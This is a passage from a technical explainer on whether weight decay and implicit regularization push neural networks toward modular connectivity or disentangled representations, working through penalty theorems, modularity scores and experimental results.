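# Do weight decay and implicit regularization make neural networks modular and disentangled?

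## Weight decay, implicit regularization and what counts as a modular solution

Weight decay shrinks each of a neural network's weights by a small fraction at every training step. A network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the next. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, and usually many different settings of the weights fit about equally well. Weight decay favours settings with small weights. Even without decay or any other penalty, training favours some settings over others because of where it starts, how noisy its steps are and which optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) it uses. Researchers call this preference implicit regularization.

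Weight decay and implicit regularization are best known as remedies for overfitting, where a network fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones. Some researchers also credit them with steering training towards solutions with separate, reusable parts and away from ones in which everything depends on everything else.

Researchers want networks with separate modules for practical reasons. Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023) write in *Modular Deep Learning* that without modules, tasks trained together can interfere with each other, and training on a new task can erase what the network learned earlier. Modules can change without disturbing the rest of the network, and they can be combined in new ways. In one of the paper's examples, a module for the Guaraní language and a module for grammatical parsing are trained separately and then combined to parse Guaraní, a task that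 lacks annotated examples. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* that modular networks do better on tasks from visual question answering to robotics, though a theoretical explanation has been hard to find. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes training for modularity to make networks easier to interpret. *Introduction*, a forum post that opened a project at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, expresses the hope that goals held in their own submodules would be easier to modify and control.

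### The training loss and the decay update

The training loss, written L, is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs miss their targets on the training examples. Let w stand for the list of all the weights. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Plain gradient descent moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

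w ← w − η∇L

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, and the method is then called stochastic gradient descent.

An L2 penalty changes what training minimizes, from L alone to L + (λ/2)Σwᵢ², where the sum runs over all the weights and λ is the regularization strength. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, used this form. The extra term adds λwᵢ to the gradient of weight i, and the step becomes

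w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L

The decay comes from the factor (1 − ηλ), which multiplies every weight at each step. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the factor is 0.9999, so a weight with zero gradient falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value over 10,000 steps. An L1 penalty adds λΣ|wᵢ| instead. Its pull towards zero is equally strong on every non-zero weight, whereas the pull of an L2 penalty shrinks in proportion to the weight.

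Some researchers write the shrinking factor as (1 − λ), without the learning rate η. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, show that decay in that form equals an L2 penalty of strength λ/η under plain stochastic gradient descent, so the same λ can mean very different things in two papers. They also prove that the equivalence fails for Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient according to the size of that weight's past gradients. Their variant, AdamW, applies the decay separately from the rescaled gradient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as a typical AdamW setting for large language models.

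Weight decay may no longer act mainly as a regularizer at that scale. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) argues that overfitting is unlikely because modern training sets contain far more data points than the network has weights, and it treats decay mainly as a way to control the course of training. On that view, an experiment that varies λ changes both how the network trains and which solution it tends to reach.

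### Preferences without a penalty

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines implicit regularization as the preference over solutions that comes from the training algorithm, the initial weights, the parameterization and the path of training, with no penalty in the objective. One of Zhao's examples trains a network with two inputs, one output and two weights on a single data point, with inputs 1 and 2 and target 1. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fits perfectly, so the solutions form a line.

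The gradient of the squared error always points along the direction (1, 2), because the inputs are 1 and 2. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent can only move along that direction, and it meets the line at (0.2, 0.4). This is the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, even though the loss doesn't penalize large weights. The result depends on the initial weights, since starting from (0.5, 0) leads to (0.6, 0.2), which fits the example equally well.

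Weight decay removes this trace of the initial weights. Krogh and Hertz describe the set of perfect solutions as a valley in the error surface. The gradient is zero everywhere along the valley floor, so without decay the weights stop wherever they reach it. With decay, the part of the weights that has no effect on the training outputs shrinks exponentially, and Krogh and Hertz conclude that even an infinitesimal decay selects the smallest-norm point in the valley. In the two-weight example, a tiny L2 penalty moves the weights from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.4), the same solution that training reaches when it starts from zero.

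The agreement depends on how the network's weights are parameterized. Zhao shows that if each weight is the square of a trainable number and these numbers start very close to zero, gradient descent approaches the non-negative solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which here is (0, 0.5). Under this parameterization, weights near zero change slowly and tend to stay there, so the network ends up relying on one connection. Deep networks multiply weights from successive layers, and their implicit regularization need not match any simple penalty.

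Besides the initial weights, the usual sources of implicit regularization are early stopping (ending training before the loss has stopped falling), the randomness of small batches, and dropout (switching off random units during training). In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate which added penalty would reproduce the effect of such a procedure by fitting a penalty to the gap between the weight updates and the gradient of the loss. For early stopping, the method returns the quadratic weight penalty that theory predicts. Label noise is another source of implicit regularization. In the experiments of *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019), training with noisy labels gave simple models, while training without the noise gave models that were not simple and depended on the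 initialization.

Interest in these effects grew out of the puzzle of why larger networks can generalize better. In the experiments of *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014), test error kept falling as networks grew past the size that already gave zero training error, even with five per cent of the labels randomized. Those runs used no penalty, dropout or weight decay. The proposed explanation was that optimization itself leads to solutions of low complexity, though the paper doesn't specify how to measure complexity. Low complexity might take the form of modularity, but the fall in test error doesn't show that the networks were modular.

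### Three properties with one name

Pfeiffer and colleagues define modularity as a correspondence between the strongly interconnected components of a system and the functions they perform. This definition combines two properties that can occur separately, and a third property is often also called modularity.

Modular connectivity depends only on the weights. The units form groups, with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. Functional modularity depends on what the units do. A set of units handles one sub-task, so removing the set damages that sub-task but not the others. In a disentangled representation, the activity of each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) carries information about only one of the independent factors that vary in the data, such as an object's shape or colour.

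Suppose a network must copy four independent numbers a, b, c and d from its inputs to its outputs through four hidden units. If it uses a separate hidden unit for each number, it has all three properties. But it can also hold a + b and a − b in the first two hidden units, and c + d and c − d in the other two. Half the sum of the first two units gives a, half their difference gives b, and the other two give c and d in the same way. The wiring still splits into two groups, and deleting one group leaves the other group's outputs intact, but no hidden unit carries a single factor.

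A network's functions can also be separable when its wiring is not modular. Suppose the inputs are two mixtures of factors a and b, a + b and a − b, and the outputs must reproduce the same two mixtures. One hidden unit can represent a and another b. Deleting the unit for a removes a from the outputs and leaves b in place. But each hidden unit must connect to every input and every output, so the wiring has no groups.

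Finally, a network could consist of two deep columns of units with no links between them, and a last unit that averages their results. Its connectivity would be about as modular as it could be, even if both columns did the same job of computing a + b.

| Network | Connectivity splits into groups | Functions sit in separate parts | One factor per hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit per number | yes | yes | yes |
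| Sums and differences within pairs | yes | yes | no |
| Mixed inputs and outputs, separate hidden units | no | yes | yes |
| Two duplicate columns | yes | no | no |

So finding groups in the weights doesn't show that the groups correspond to anything in the task. When experimenters build the data from known modules or factors, they can run the strongest test, which is to check whether what the network learned matches them (structural recovery).

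The "modular" in modular arithmetic is unrelated to these senses. Modular arithmetic is arithmetic with remainders, as on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. It is a popular training task in this field, but a network that learns to do modular addition need not be modular in any of the senses above.

### A score for connectivity

Network scientists measure grouped connectivity with a number Q, which they also call modularity. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains why counting the links between groups is not enough: putting every unit into one group leaves no links between groups and tells nobody anything. Q therefore compares the links inside the groups with the number to expect if the same links fell at random. *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026), a study of research literature,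 gives the version for links of unequal strength:

Q = (1/2W) Σᵢⱼ (wᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2W) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between units i and j, kᵢ is the total strength of all links at unit i, and W is the total strength of all links. The group that contains unit i is cᵢ, and δ equals 1 when two units share a group and 0 otherwise. For a neural network, the natural choice of strength is the absolute value of the weight, ignoring its direction.

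The sum is easier by hand in the per-group form that appears in *Overlapping modularity at the critical point of k-clique percolation* (2013). For each group, take the fraction of all links that lie inside it, subtract the square of the group's share of all link ends, and add up the results. Let four units A, B, C and D form a chain, A–B–C–D, with three links of strength 1, and divide them into {A, B} and {C, D}. Each group contains one link of the three and holds three of the six link ends, so

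Q = 2 × (1/3 − (1/2)²) = 1/6 ≈ 0.17

Weakening the middle link, B–C, to 0.2 reduces the total strength to 2.2. Each group then contains 1/2.2 of the total, and Q rises to 0.41. Removing the link raises Q to 0.5. Dividing the original chain poorly, into {A, C} and {B, D}, leaves no link inside a group and lowers Q to −0.5. Putting everything in a single group always gives a Q of 0.

Halving all three links, however, doesn't change Q, because Q depends only on their relative strengths. Weight decay alone also leaves Q unchanged, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor. If Q rises during training with decay, the rise must come from the gradient of the loss, which rebuilds some weights while others shrink.

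The score also confirms that connectivity and disentanglement are different properties. In the copying network that works with sums and differences within pairs, the division into the two pairs scores 0.5, although no hidden unit carries a single factor. In the network with mixed inputs and outputs, the hidden units are perfectly disentangled, but no division of the units scores above zero. A positive Q is weak evidence by itself, because a search for the best division will find positive scores in random networks too. It should be compared with a baseline, such as the best score for the same weights after shuffling.

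### The connection-cost argument

*Regularization Causes Modularity Causes Generalization*, a post on the forum LessWrong that its author labels "exploratory", gives the simplest argument that penalties should produce modules. Nearly all of a network's parameters are connection weights, so a penalty on parameters mostly penalizes connections. Connections that contribute nothing to the network's performance should therefore disappear, including unneeded connections between modules.

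Once training with an L2 penalty has settled, the two terms in the update rule cancel, so ∇L = −λw. A weight of 2 can therefore persist only if reducing it slightly would raise the loss at a rate of 2λ per unit. A weight that doesn't affect the loss shrinks towards zero. Suppose the task consists of separate sub-tasks and the network already has a group of units working on each. Connections within a group survive because they lower the loss, while those between groups don't lower it and so fade. Q then rises, as it did in the four-unit chain when the middle link weakened.

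A similar argument applies to implicit regularization. If training starts from very small weights, the cross-connections are almost absent, and gradient descent strengthens them only if doing so reduces the loss. The strongest form of the hypothesis is that weight decay or a small initialization is enough to uncover a task's modular structure, that the resulting groups match the task's real parts, and that more decay gives cleaner groups until the network can no longer fit the data.

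The post cites measurements by Filan and colleagues, which it reads as showing that L1 and L2 penalties and the pruning of weak weights all make networks more modular. It also cites work by Clune and colleagues, who explicitly penalized connections. The post lists dropout and repeated switching between related goals as further causes of modularity, but dropout is harder to explain as a penalty on connections. When a commenter suggested that it might just be another such penalty, the post's author replied that it could equally have the opposite effect, with units forming extra connections to guard against the loss of any one. The second half of the post's title claims that modularity is what makes regularized networks generalize. That could be false even if penalties do create modules, and vice versa.

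Researchers hoped that penalties would simplify a network's structure long before the post. Hanson and Pratt, in *Comparing Biases for Minimal Network Construction with Back-Propagation*, wrote in the 1980s that the intuition behind weight decay was to reduce the number of connections and hidden units. They considered it a drawback that uniform decay shrinks large weights at the same rate as small ones, so they tried penalties that act on all the weights of a hidden unit together. On small logic problems, starting from ten hidden units, these penalties left fewer units in use, but as many as 75 per cent of the runs on parity (deciding whether the number of ones in the input is odd) failed to converge in the time allowed. Hanson and Pratt counted the hidden units in use and, on a speech task, tested accuracy on new samples, but they did not look for groups among the remaining units, and a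 smaller network does not necessarily have separate parts.

The weak point of the connection-cost argument is the word "unneeded", which suits a connection that contributes nothing regardless of the other weights. Often, though, connections can substitute for one another, so whether one is needed depends on the others. In Zhao's two-weight example, either connection could do the whole job alone. An L1 penalty drops one of them, because the sum of absolute weights is 0.5 for (0, 0.5) and 0.6 for (0.2, 0.4). An L2 penalty can favor having more connections, and here it keeps both, because the sum of squares is 0.25 for (0, 0.5) and 0.20 for (0.2, 0.4).

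## Theory: which solutions a squared-weight penalty prefers

In the two-weight example, each weight had a fixed role. In a network with a hidden layer, the hidden units can represent the data in many different ways, as long as the next layer's weights compensate. The sum of squared weights is often the same for all of these representations.

### A tie between mixed and unmixed networks

A simple example is a network that must copy two inputs, a and b, to two outputs through two hidden units. The network is linear, so each unit just adds up its weighted inputs. W₁ is the matrix (table) of weights from the inputs to the hidden units, and W₂ is the matrix of weights from the hidden units to the outputs. The obvious solution sends a through one hidden unit and b through the other, with four weights of 1 and four of 0.

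In another solution, the first layer rotates the pair (a, b) by an angle θ (W₁ = R) and the second layer rotates it back (W₂ = Rᵀ), so the outputs are still exactly a and b. The first hidden unit then carries a cos θ − b sin θ, and the second carries a sin θ + b cos θ. At 45 degrees, these are about 0.71(a − b) and 0.71(a + b), so each unit depends equally on both inputs.

The squared weights in each row of a rotation matrix add up to 1, because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. The two matrices have four rows between them, so the sum of squared weights is 4 at every angle. An L2 penalty therefore adds the same amount to the loss of the unmixed network and the fully mixed one at 45 degrees, whatever the value of λ. It adds 0.2 to each with λ = 0.1 and 20 to each with λ = 10. The penalty favors neither network, although the connectivity score Q is 0.5 for the unmixed network and 0 for the fully mixed one.

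The sum of absolute weights, 4(|cos θ| + |sin θ|), does depend on the angle. It is 4 for the unmixed network and 5.66 at 45 degrees, so an L1 penalty favours the unmixed network here. But it does so because that network's hidden units line up with the inputs and outputs, which needn't be the factors. If the network had to copy two mixtures of the factors, an L1 penalty would favour hidden units that carry those mixtures.

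The L2 tie extends beyond copying to any linear network with one hidden layer, however many hidden units it has. For any orthogonal matrix R, replacing W₁ by RW₁ and W₂ by W₂Rᵀ leaves both the outputs and the sum of squared weights unchanged.

Training doesn't resolve the tie either. The decay step multiplies every weight by the same factor, so it doesn't change the angle. If two networks start with weights that differ only by a rotation of the hidden units, their weights still differ by that same rotation after every step of plain gradient descent. Initial weights are usually drawn independently from a normal distribution, which makes every rotation equally likely at the start and therefore at the end. The chance of landing exactly on the unmixed solution is then zero.

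### What a larger λ removes

In a chain of two weights, w₁ and w₂, the output depends only on their product z = w₁w₂. For a given z, the sum of squares is smallest, at 2|z|, when the two weights are equal in size. The L2 penalty (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) is then λ|z|, which is an L1 penalty on the product, so a larger λ pushes the product more strongly toward zero.

The same holds for whole matrices, with singular values in place of |z|. A linear map of two inputs turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipse's two half-axes. *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) proves that an L2 penalty on both layers of a two-layer linear network is equivalent to a penalty on the nuclear norm of the combined map W₂W₁, which is the sum of its singular values. The proof shows that no pair of matrices with a given product has a penalty below this sum, then constructs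 a pair that reaches it by giving each layer the square roots of the product's singular values.

So the penalty on a balanced network depends on what the network computes, not on how that computation is divided among the hidden units. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) proves a version of this result for LoRA, a popular method that adapts a trained model by adding the product of two narrow matrices to its existing weights.

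*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains that the nuclear norm is a stand-in for the number of non-zero singular values, just as a sum of absolute weights is a stand-in for the number of non-zero weights. The textbook also gives a result by Cai and colleagues that the best compromise between matching a target matrix and keeping the nuclear norm small comes from subtracting the same amount from each of the target's singular values and setting any that would become negative to zero. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the loss is half the average squared error, that amount is exactly λ.

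Suppose the outputs should be 3a and b, so that the target has singular values 3 and 1. At λ = 0.5 these shrink to 2.5 and 0.5. The network underestimates both outputs, and at an angle of 45 degrees both hidden units still carry both factors. At λ = 1.5 the values become 1.5 and 0, so the network no longer represents b. Each hidden unit then carries a single factor, but only because a is the only one left. This would count as an improvement on a measure of unit specialization alone, but not on a measure of structural recovery. With a third factor c of strength 2, the network at λ = 1.5 would keep a and c at strengths 1.5 and 0.5, and its hidden units could mix the two at any angle without increasing the penalty.

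Weight decay can also remove a combination of factors instead of a single factor. Suppose the desired outputs are 2a + b and a + 2b. The singular values are again 3 and 1, but they now belong to the sum a + b and the difference a − b. At λ = 1.5 the network loses the difference, and both outputs become 0.75(a + b). a and b can no longer be recovered separately from the outputs, and more decay only shrinks the outputs further.

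### Fewer neurons, and shared ones

Most practical networks aren't linear. Many use the ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and replaces negative values with zero. Because the ReLU acts on each hidden unit separately, rotating the hidden units generally changes the outputs, so the simple proof of the tie no longer works.

The ReLU allows fewer ways to change the weights without changing the outputs, but a unit's incoming weights can still be doubled if its outgoing weights are halved. Let p be the length of the unit's incoming weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and q the length of its outgoing weights. The L2 penalty for that unit is (λ/2)(p² + q²). Since (p − q)² can't be negative, the penalty is at least λpq, with equality when p = q. For example, a unit with p = 4 and q = 1 has a penalty of 8.5λ. Halving its incoming weights and doubling its outgoing ones gives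 p = q = 2, which reduces the penalty to 4λ without changing the outputs.

Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, call this balance between incoming and outgoing weights the neural balance theorem. It holds for every ReLU unit in a network that minimizes the penalized loss. For a network with one hidden layer, the L2 penalty therefore reduces to

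λ Σₖ |incoming weights of unit k| · |outgoing weights of unit k|

where the bars denote length. The penalty resembles an L1 penalty on whole units, because its pull on a unit doesn't fade as the unit's contribution shrinks. Units that contribute too little disappear, and a network under a larger λ tends to keep fewer of them. In a ReLU network, ordinary weight decay thus already acts on whole hidden units, as Hanson and Pratt's special penalties did.

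Within a unit, however, the penalty depends only on the lengths of the incoming and outgoing weight vectors, so a unit can have many connections with little extra penalty. Suppose two outputs need the same feature, each with a weight of 1, and the incoming weights that compute the feature have length 1. Two separate units, one for each output, have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. One shared unit has outgoing weights (1, 1), whose length is √2, so its penalty is 1.41. With ten outputs, the penalty is 10 for separate units and 3.16 for one shared unit.

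Shenouda and colleagues prove that two hidden units needn't have identical features for weight decay to favour merging them. If the units serve separate sets of outputs and their incoming weights are close enough, replacing them with one shared unit lowers the penalized loss, despite introducing a small error. How close the weights must be depends on λ and the data. Among the patterns the paper compares, weight decay favours a few hidden units that every output uses over a few separate units for each output.

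The squared-weight penalty removes duplicate copies of a common feature, so the network computes the feature once and both outputs share it. Sharing is one way to get reusable parts, but it works against separate modules. An engineer who wants to change one output without affecting the other would prefer each output to have its own copy.

Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024), in *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions*, show that the penalty can favor sharing hidden units even between unrelated tasks. They consider a ReLU network with one input and several outputs, each of which must pass exactly through its own set of points. Each output is a line with bends, and each hidden unit produces a bend at one position. The penalty for a given position is the square root of the sum of the squared slope changes across all outputs. If one task needs a slope change of 3 at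 some position and another needs a change of 4 at the same position, a shared unit has a penalty of √(3² + 4²) = 5, whereas two separate units have a total penalty of 3 + 4 = 7.

The paper proves that replacing a bend between two neighbouring data points with a straight line never raises the penalty. With two or more tasks, it lowers the penalty except in cases that have probability zero when the points are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. The solution with the smallest penalty therefore joins neighbouring points with straight lines in every task, and every hidden unit contributes to every output. With a single task, there are often infinitely many solutions with the smallest penalty, and which one the network reaches may depend on the initial weights. The straight-line solution isn't generally the one with the fewest units.

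All the tasks in this theorem take the same single number as input, so modules have no separate inputs to divide among themselves. The paper extends its analysis to several inputs only approximately, for large numbers of tasks. The theorem still disproves the general claim that weight decay keeps unrelated tasks separate.

When tasks do have separate inputs, the ReLU can help keep them separate inside the network. Suppose one output is |x₁| and the other is |x₂|. Whatever the penalty, a network with one hidden layer that fits both everywhere must have some units that bend where x₁ = 0 and others that bend where x₂ = 0. But if the target is linear, separate and mixed solutions again have the same penalty. To copy x₁ and x₂, a ReLU network can use one unit for the positive part and one for the negative part of each number. Each of these four units adds 1 to the penalty, and the total is still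 4 if the network rotates the pair first and splits the rotated numbers instead.

Deeper networks can also mix the inputs in one layer and separate them in a later one. Qian, Liang and Fiete trained such networks on four independent nonlinear functions and found that noise that acts like an L2 penalty produced no modules (*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, 2025).

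### How a charge on activity breaks the tie

The best theoretical case that regularization can disentangle representations comes from neuroscience. It combines weight decay with nonnegative activity, which holds for both neurons' firing rates and ReLU outputs, and a penalty on squared activity, which represents the energy that firing uses. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, prove that under certain conditions the nonnegative code with the smallest total penalty has one factor per unit.

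An example with two factors shows the reason. The factors, s₁ and s₂, are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. A hidden unit that represents s₁ needs an offset of 1 to stay nonnegative, so z₁ = s₁ + 1. Its average squared activity is the variance of s₁ plus the square of the offset, or 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. The second unit, z₂ = s₂ + 1, has the same average squared activity, so the total is about 2.67.

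Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes one unit carry (s₁ + s₂)/√2, which falls to −√2 when both factors are −1. This unit therefore needs an offset of √2, and its average squared activity is 1/3 + 2 = 7/3. The other unit carries the difference, which reaches −√2 at a different corner of the square, so it needs the same offset. The total average squared activity is 4.67. Mixing the factors leaves the variance unchanged but requires larger offsets, because some data points combine extreme values of both factors.

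The comparison reverses if no data lie in the corners, where both factors are extreme. Suppose the data are uniform on the diamond |s₁| + |s₂| ≤ 1, so that one factor must be near zero whenever the other is extreme. Each factor still ranges from −1 to 1, but its variance is 1/6. The penalty for the unmixed code is 2 × (1/6 + 1) = 2.33. The rotated units range only from −0.71 to 0.71, so the squared offset is 1/2 and the penalty is 2 × (1/6 + 1/2) = 1.33.

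| Rotation of the code | Sum of squared weights | Activity cost, square | Activity cost, diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (unmixed) | 4 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| 15° | 4 | 3.67 | 2.20 |
| 30° | 4 | 4.40 | 1.83 |
| 45° (fully mixed) | 4 | 4.67 | 1.33 |

In both cases, the activity penalty determines whether the code is unmixed, and the weight penalty doesn't affect the outcome. Some weight penalty is still necessary, because without it the network could shrink its activities towards zero and enlarge the outgoing weights to compensate, making the activity penalty ineffective.

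The first theorem of Whittington and colleagues generalizes the square. It assumes independent factors with the same variance σ² and the same range, from −a to a. The activities must be linear functions of the factors plus an offset, and their total variance C is fixed. If Mⱼₖ is the weight of factor k in unit j, the smallest activity cost for a given M is

(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|

The first term is the same for every code. The second is zero only if no unit combines two factors. For the square at 45 degrees, the first term is 2.67 and the second is 2, which add up to the 4.67 in the table.

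In their second theorem, the network receives only mixtures of the factors and must reproduce these mixtures exactly from its hidden units, while the sum of squared outgoing weights stays fixed. The unmixed code is still optimal if the factors enter the data along perpendicular directions and with equal strength. Whittington and colleagues show that these conditions hold approximately when random weights combine a few factors into many observed numbers.

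### How far the factors must spread

Independence is a stronger condition than the result needs. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) give a necessary and sufficient condition for a disentangled representation, which they call a modular code. The condition applies to any finite dataset. They consider a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes its inputs in a hidden layer and reconstructs them from it. Here the inputs are the factors themselves, the reconstruction must be exact, the hidden activities must be nonnegative, and there are more hidden units than factors. Training minimizes the average squared activity plus λ times the squared weights.

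Measure each factor from its average, and flip its sign if necessary so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. Now consider a unit that would combine the factors with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. The cheapest code is unmixed if, for every such combination of two or more factors,

(min Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

The minimum is over the data points, and the angle brackets denote an average over them. The first term on the left is the squared offset that the mixed unit needs, and the second accounts for correlations between factors. The right side is the sum of the squared offsets of separate units that carry the same factors at the same strengths. On the square, the inequality becomes (|w₁| + |w₂|)² > w₁² + w₂², which holds whenever both weights are non-zero. On the diamond, the left side is the larger of w₁² and w₂², so the inequality always fails.

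The condition doesn't involve the regularization strength λ, so if the data satisfy it, any positive λ gives an unmixed optimum, and otherwise no λ does. The proof shows that, for given encoding strengths, the weight penalty is smallest whenever the network encodes the factors in perpendicular directions, which every rotation of the unmixed code does.

Dorrell and colleagues also state the condition geometrically. The unmixed code has the lowest penalty exactly when the convex hull of the data (the tightest shape without dents that contains every point) encloses a certain ellipse. The ellipse's size depends on the lowest value of each factor, and its tilt depends on the factors' correlations. For uncorrelated factors that range from −1 to 1, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The square encloses this circle but the diamond fits inside it, so the unmixed code has the lowest penalty only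 for the square. If all four corners of the square are trimmed along the lines |s₁| + |s₂| = t, the unmixed code still has the lowest penalty until t falls to 1.41, where the cuts touch the circle.

So factors can be strongly correlated and still end up in separate units, as long as every pair of factors reaches all combinations of its extreme values somewhere in the data, however rarely. For such data, the result also holds for activity penalties with any power above one, and for factors with several dimensions, such as an angle on a circle. When the penalty is on the plain sum of activities, mixed codes can have the same penalty as unmixed ones.

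### Where the proof stops

The claim that even a very rare combination of factors can keep the optimal code unmixed assumes exact reconstruction. Dorrell and colleagues tested a dataset of the four corners of a square, in which one corner had a probability of 0.01 and the other three were equally likely. The optimal code was unmixed when reconstruction errors were penalized heavily, but with a lighter penalty the network reconstructed the rare corner inaccurately and mixed the factors. Lowering the penalty on reconstruction errors is equivalent to raising all the other penalties together, so stronger regularization here removed the unmixed structure that weaker regularization had produced.

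The second theorem by Whittington and colleagues also requires the code to be linear in the factors. The published version left this assumption out, and the theorem is false without it. Their correction, made after Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted the error, includes a counterexample. Rotating independent factors on the square by 45 degrees gives u and v, and four units carry the positive parts of u, v, −u and −v. Every unit depends on both factors, yet the activity penalty is 0.67, half the 1.33 for the best linear code with the same sum of squared outgoing weights.

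The activity penalty for this mixed code is the average of u² + v², which equals the average of s₁² + s₂² at any angle of rotation. Splitting the original factors into positive and negative parts would give the same penalty, 0.67, and the correction proves that no nonnegative code with the same outgoing weight penalty can have a lower one. So this mixed code ties with an unmixed one, as in the linear network, even though activity is now nonnegative and penalized. A layer of ReLU units can produce exactly this kind of code, so the theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks in general, and the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

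Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, relax the last restriction, on how the factors enter the data, by extending the condition to factors whose directions in the input overlap. They find that weight penalties then push the hidden codes of those factors to overlap too. This can make the optimal code mix factors that it would otherwise separate or, occasionally, separate factors that it would otherwise mix.

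For example, suppose the inputs are x₁ = s₁ + 0.5s₂ and x₂ = 0.87s₂, so that the two factors enter along directions 60 degrees apart. A linear network that must reproduce x₁ and x₂ can pass them through its hidden units with squared weights that sum to 4. This is the minimum, because both singular values of a copying map are 1. To hold s₁ and s₂ in separate units, the first layer must undo the overlap and the second must restore it. With the best scaling, the squared weights then sum to 4.62. The weight penalty is therefore no longer neutral but favors the mixed code, and a larger λ increases that advantage. Whittington and colleagues similarly suggest, without a full proof, that for general mixtures the unmixed code is preferred when the weight penalty is small.

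### Tests on trained networks

Whittington and colleagues first trained a network with one hidden layer on six independent factors. The inputs were a rotated mixture of the factors, and the targets were six random combinations of them. To measure disentanglement, they calculated how much of each active unit's information about the factors concerned the one it encoded most strongly. They averaged these shares and rescaled the result, so that 0 means every unit encodes all the factors equally and 1 means every unit encodes a single factor. With nonnegative activity, an activity penalty and a weight penalty, the network formed a distinct sub-network for each factor. When they removed any one of the three, the hidden units mixed the factors.

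That last comparison matters most for weight decay, because standard training often combines ReLU units with weight decay but seldom penalizes activity. In this test, ReLU units and weight decay didn't disentangle the factors without the activity penalty. Penalties that favour sparse activities or sparse weights didn't disentangle them either. For sparse weights, the likely reason is the one that applied to the L1 penalty in the copying network. The solution with the fewest connections follows the inputs as given, and here the inputs were mixtures of the factors.

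Networks with five hidden layers gave similar results under the three constraints. On linear data, every layer separated the factors. When Whittington and colleagues cubed the inputs so that the early layers had to compute a nonlinear function, those layers mixed the factors and only the later ones separated them. Autoencoders given 50 numbers generated from six factors also recovered the factors under all three constraints, even when the numbers were nonlinear mixtures of the factors.

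Dorrell and colleagues tested their prediction that missing corners matter more than correlation. In linear autoencoders, removing a single critical data point turned an unmixed optimum into a mixed one. Across many generated datasets, their inequality predicted which optimal codes would be unmixed, while a standard measure of statistical dependence between the factors did not.

Dorrell and colleagues then trained a nonlinear network on images with a single lit pixel to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. When region and position varied independently, the hidden units separated the two answers with ReLU units and penalties on activities and weights, but not without these constraints. When they removed extreme combinations of region and position from the training data, the units became increasingly mixed. Correlations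 that created just as much statistical dependence but kept the extreme combinations caused less mixing, and removing the combinations along the diagonal caused none.

The pattern held for a nonlinear autoencoder, and for a method that uses heavily regularized weights and a code restricted to discrete values to learn from realistic images of a robot arm. It also held for recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back at every step. A linear recurrent network that had to produce two waves kept them in separate units when the ratio of their frequencies was irrational, but mixed them when one frequency was a whole multiple of the other. For example, if the waves are cos t and cos 2t, the second is always +1 when the first is +1 or −1, so two of the four corners, (+1, −1) and (−1, −1), never occur.

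These tests support the theory's account of which data lead to separate units, and they do so in networks that its proofs don't cover. They provide less evidence about the strength of weight decay, which Dorrell and colleagues' condition doesn't include. Whittington and colleagues varied that strength in one experiment with a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a few noisy numbers and reconstructs the image from them. The images came from Shapes3D, a collection of computer-drawn scenes with six known factors. The network's loss already penalizes the size of the code, so they added only a nonnegativity constraint and a weight penalty on part of the decoder, the half that reconstructs the image.

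Raising the strength of that penalty from 0.01 to 1 improved the disentanglement score, and the best networks still reconstructed the images well. The linear theory doesn't predict this improvement, since λ drops out of its condition when reconstruction is exact. The improvement may come from the nonlinear decoder or from imperfect reconstruction. Training also constrained activity to be nonnegative and penalized the code, so the result doesn't apply to weight decay alone.

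## Studies of the optimizer: what changing the weight decay setting changes

In theory, λ is the strength of the penalty on squared weights, but in practice it is an optimizer setting whose effect depends on how the optimizer scales its steps and whether the network's layers normalize their outputs.

### An L2 penalty inside Adam and decay outside it

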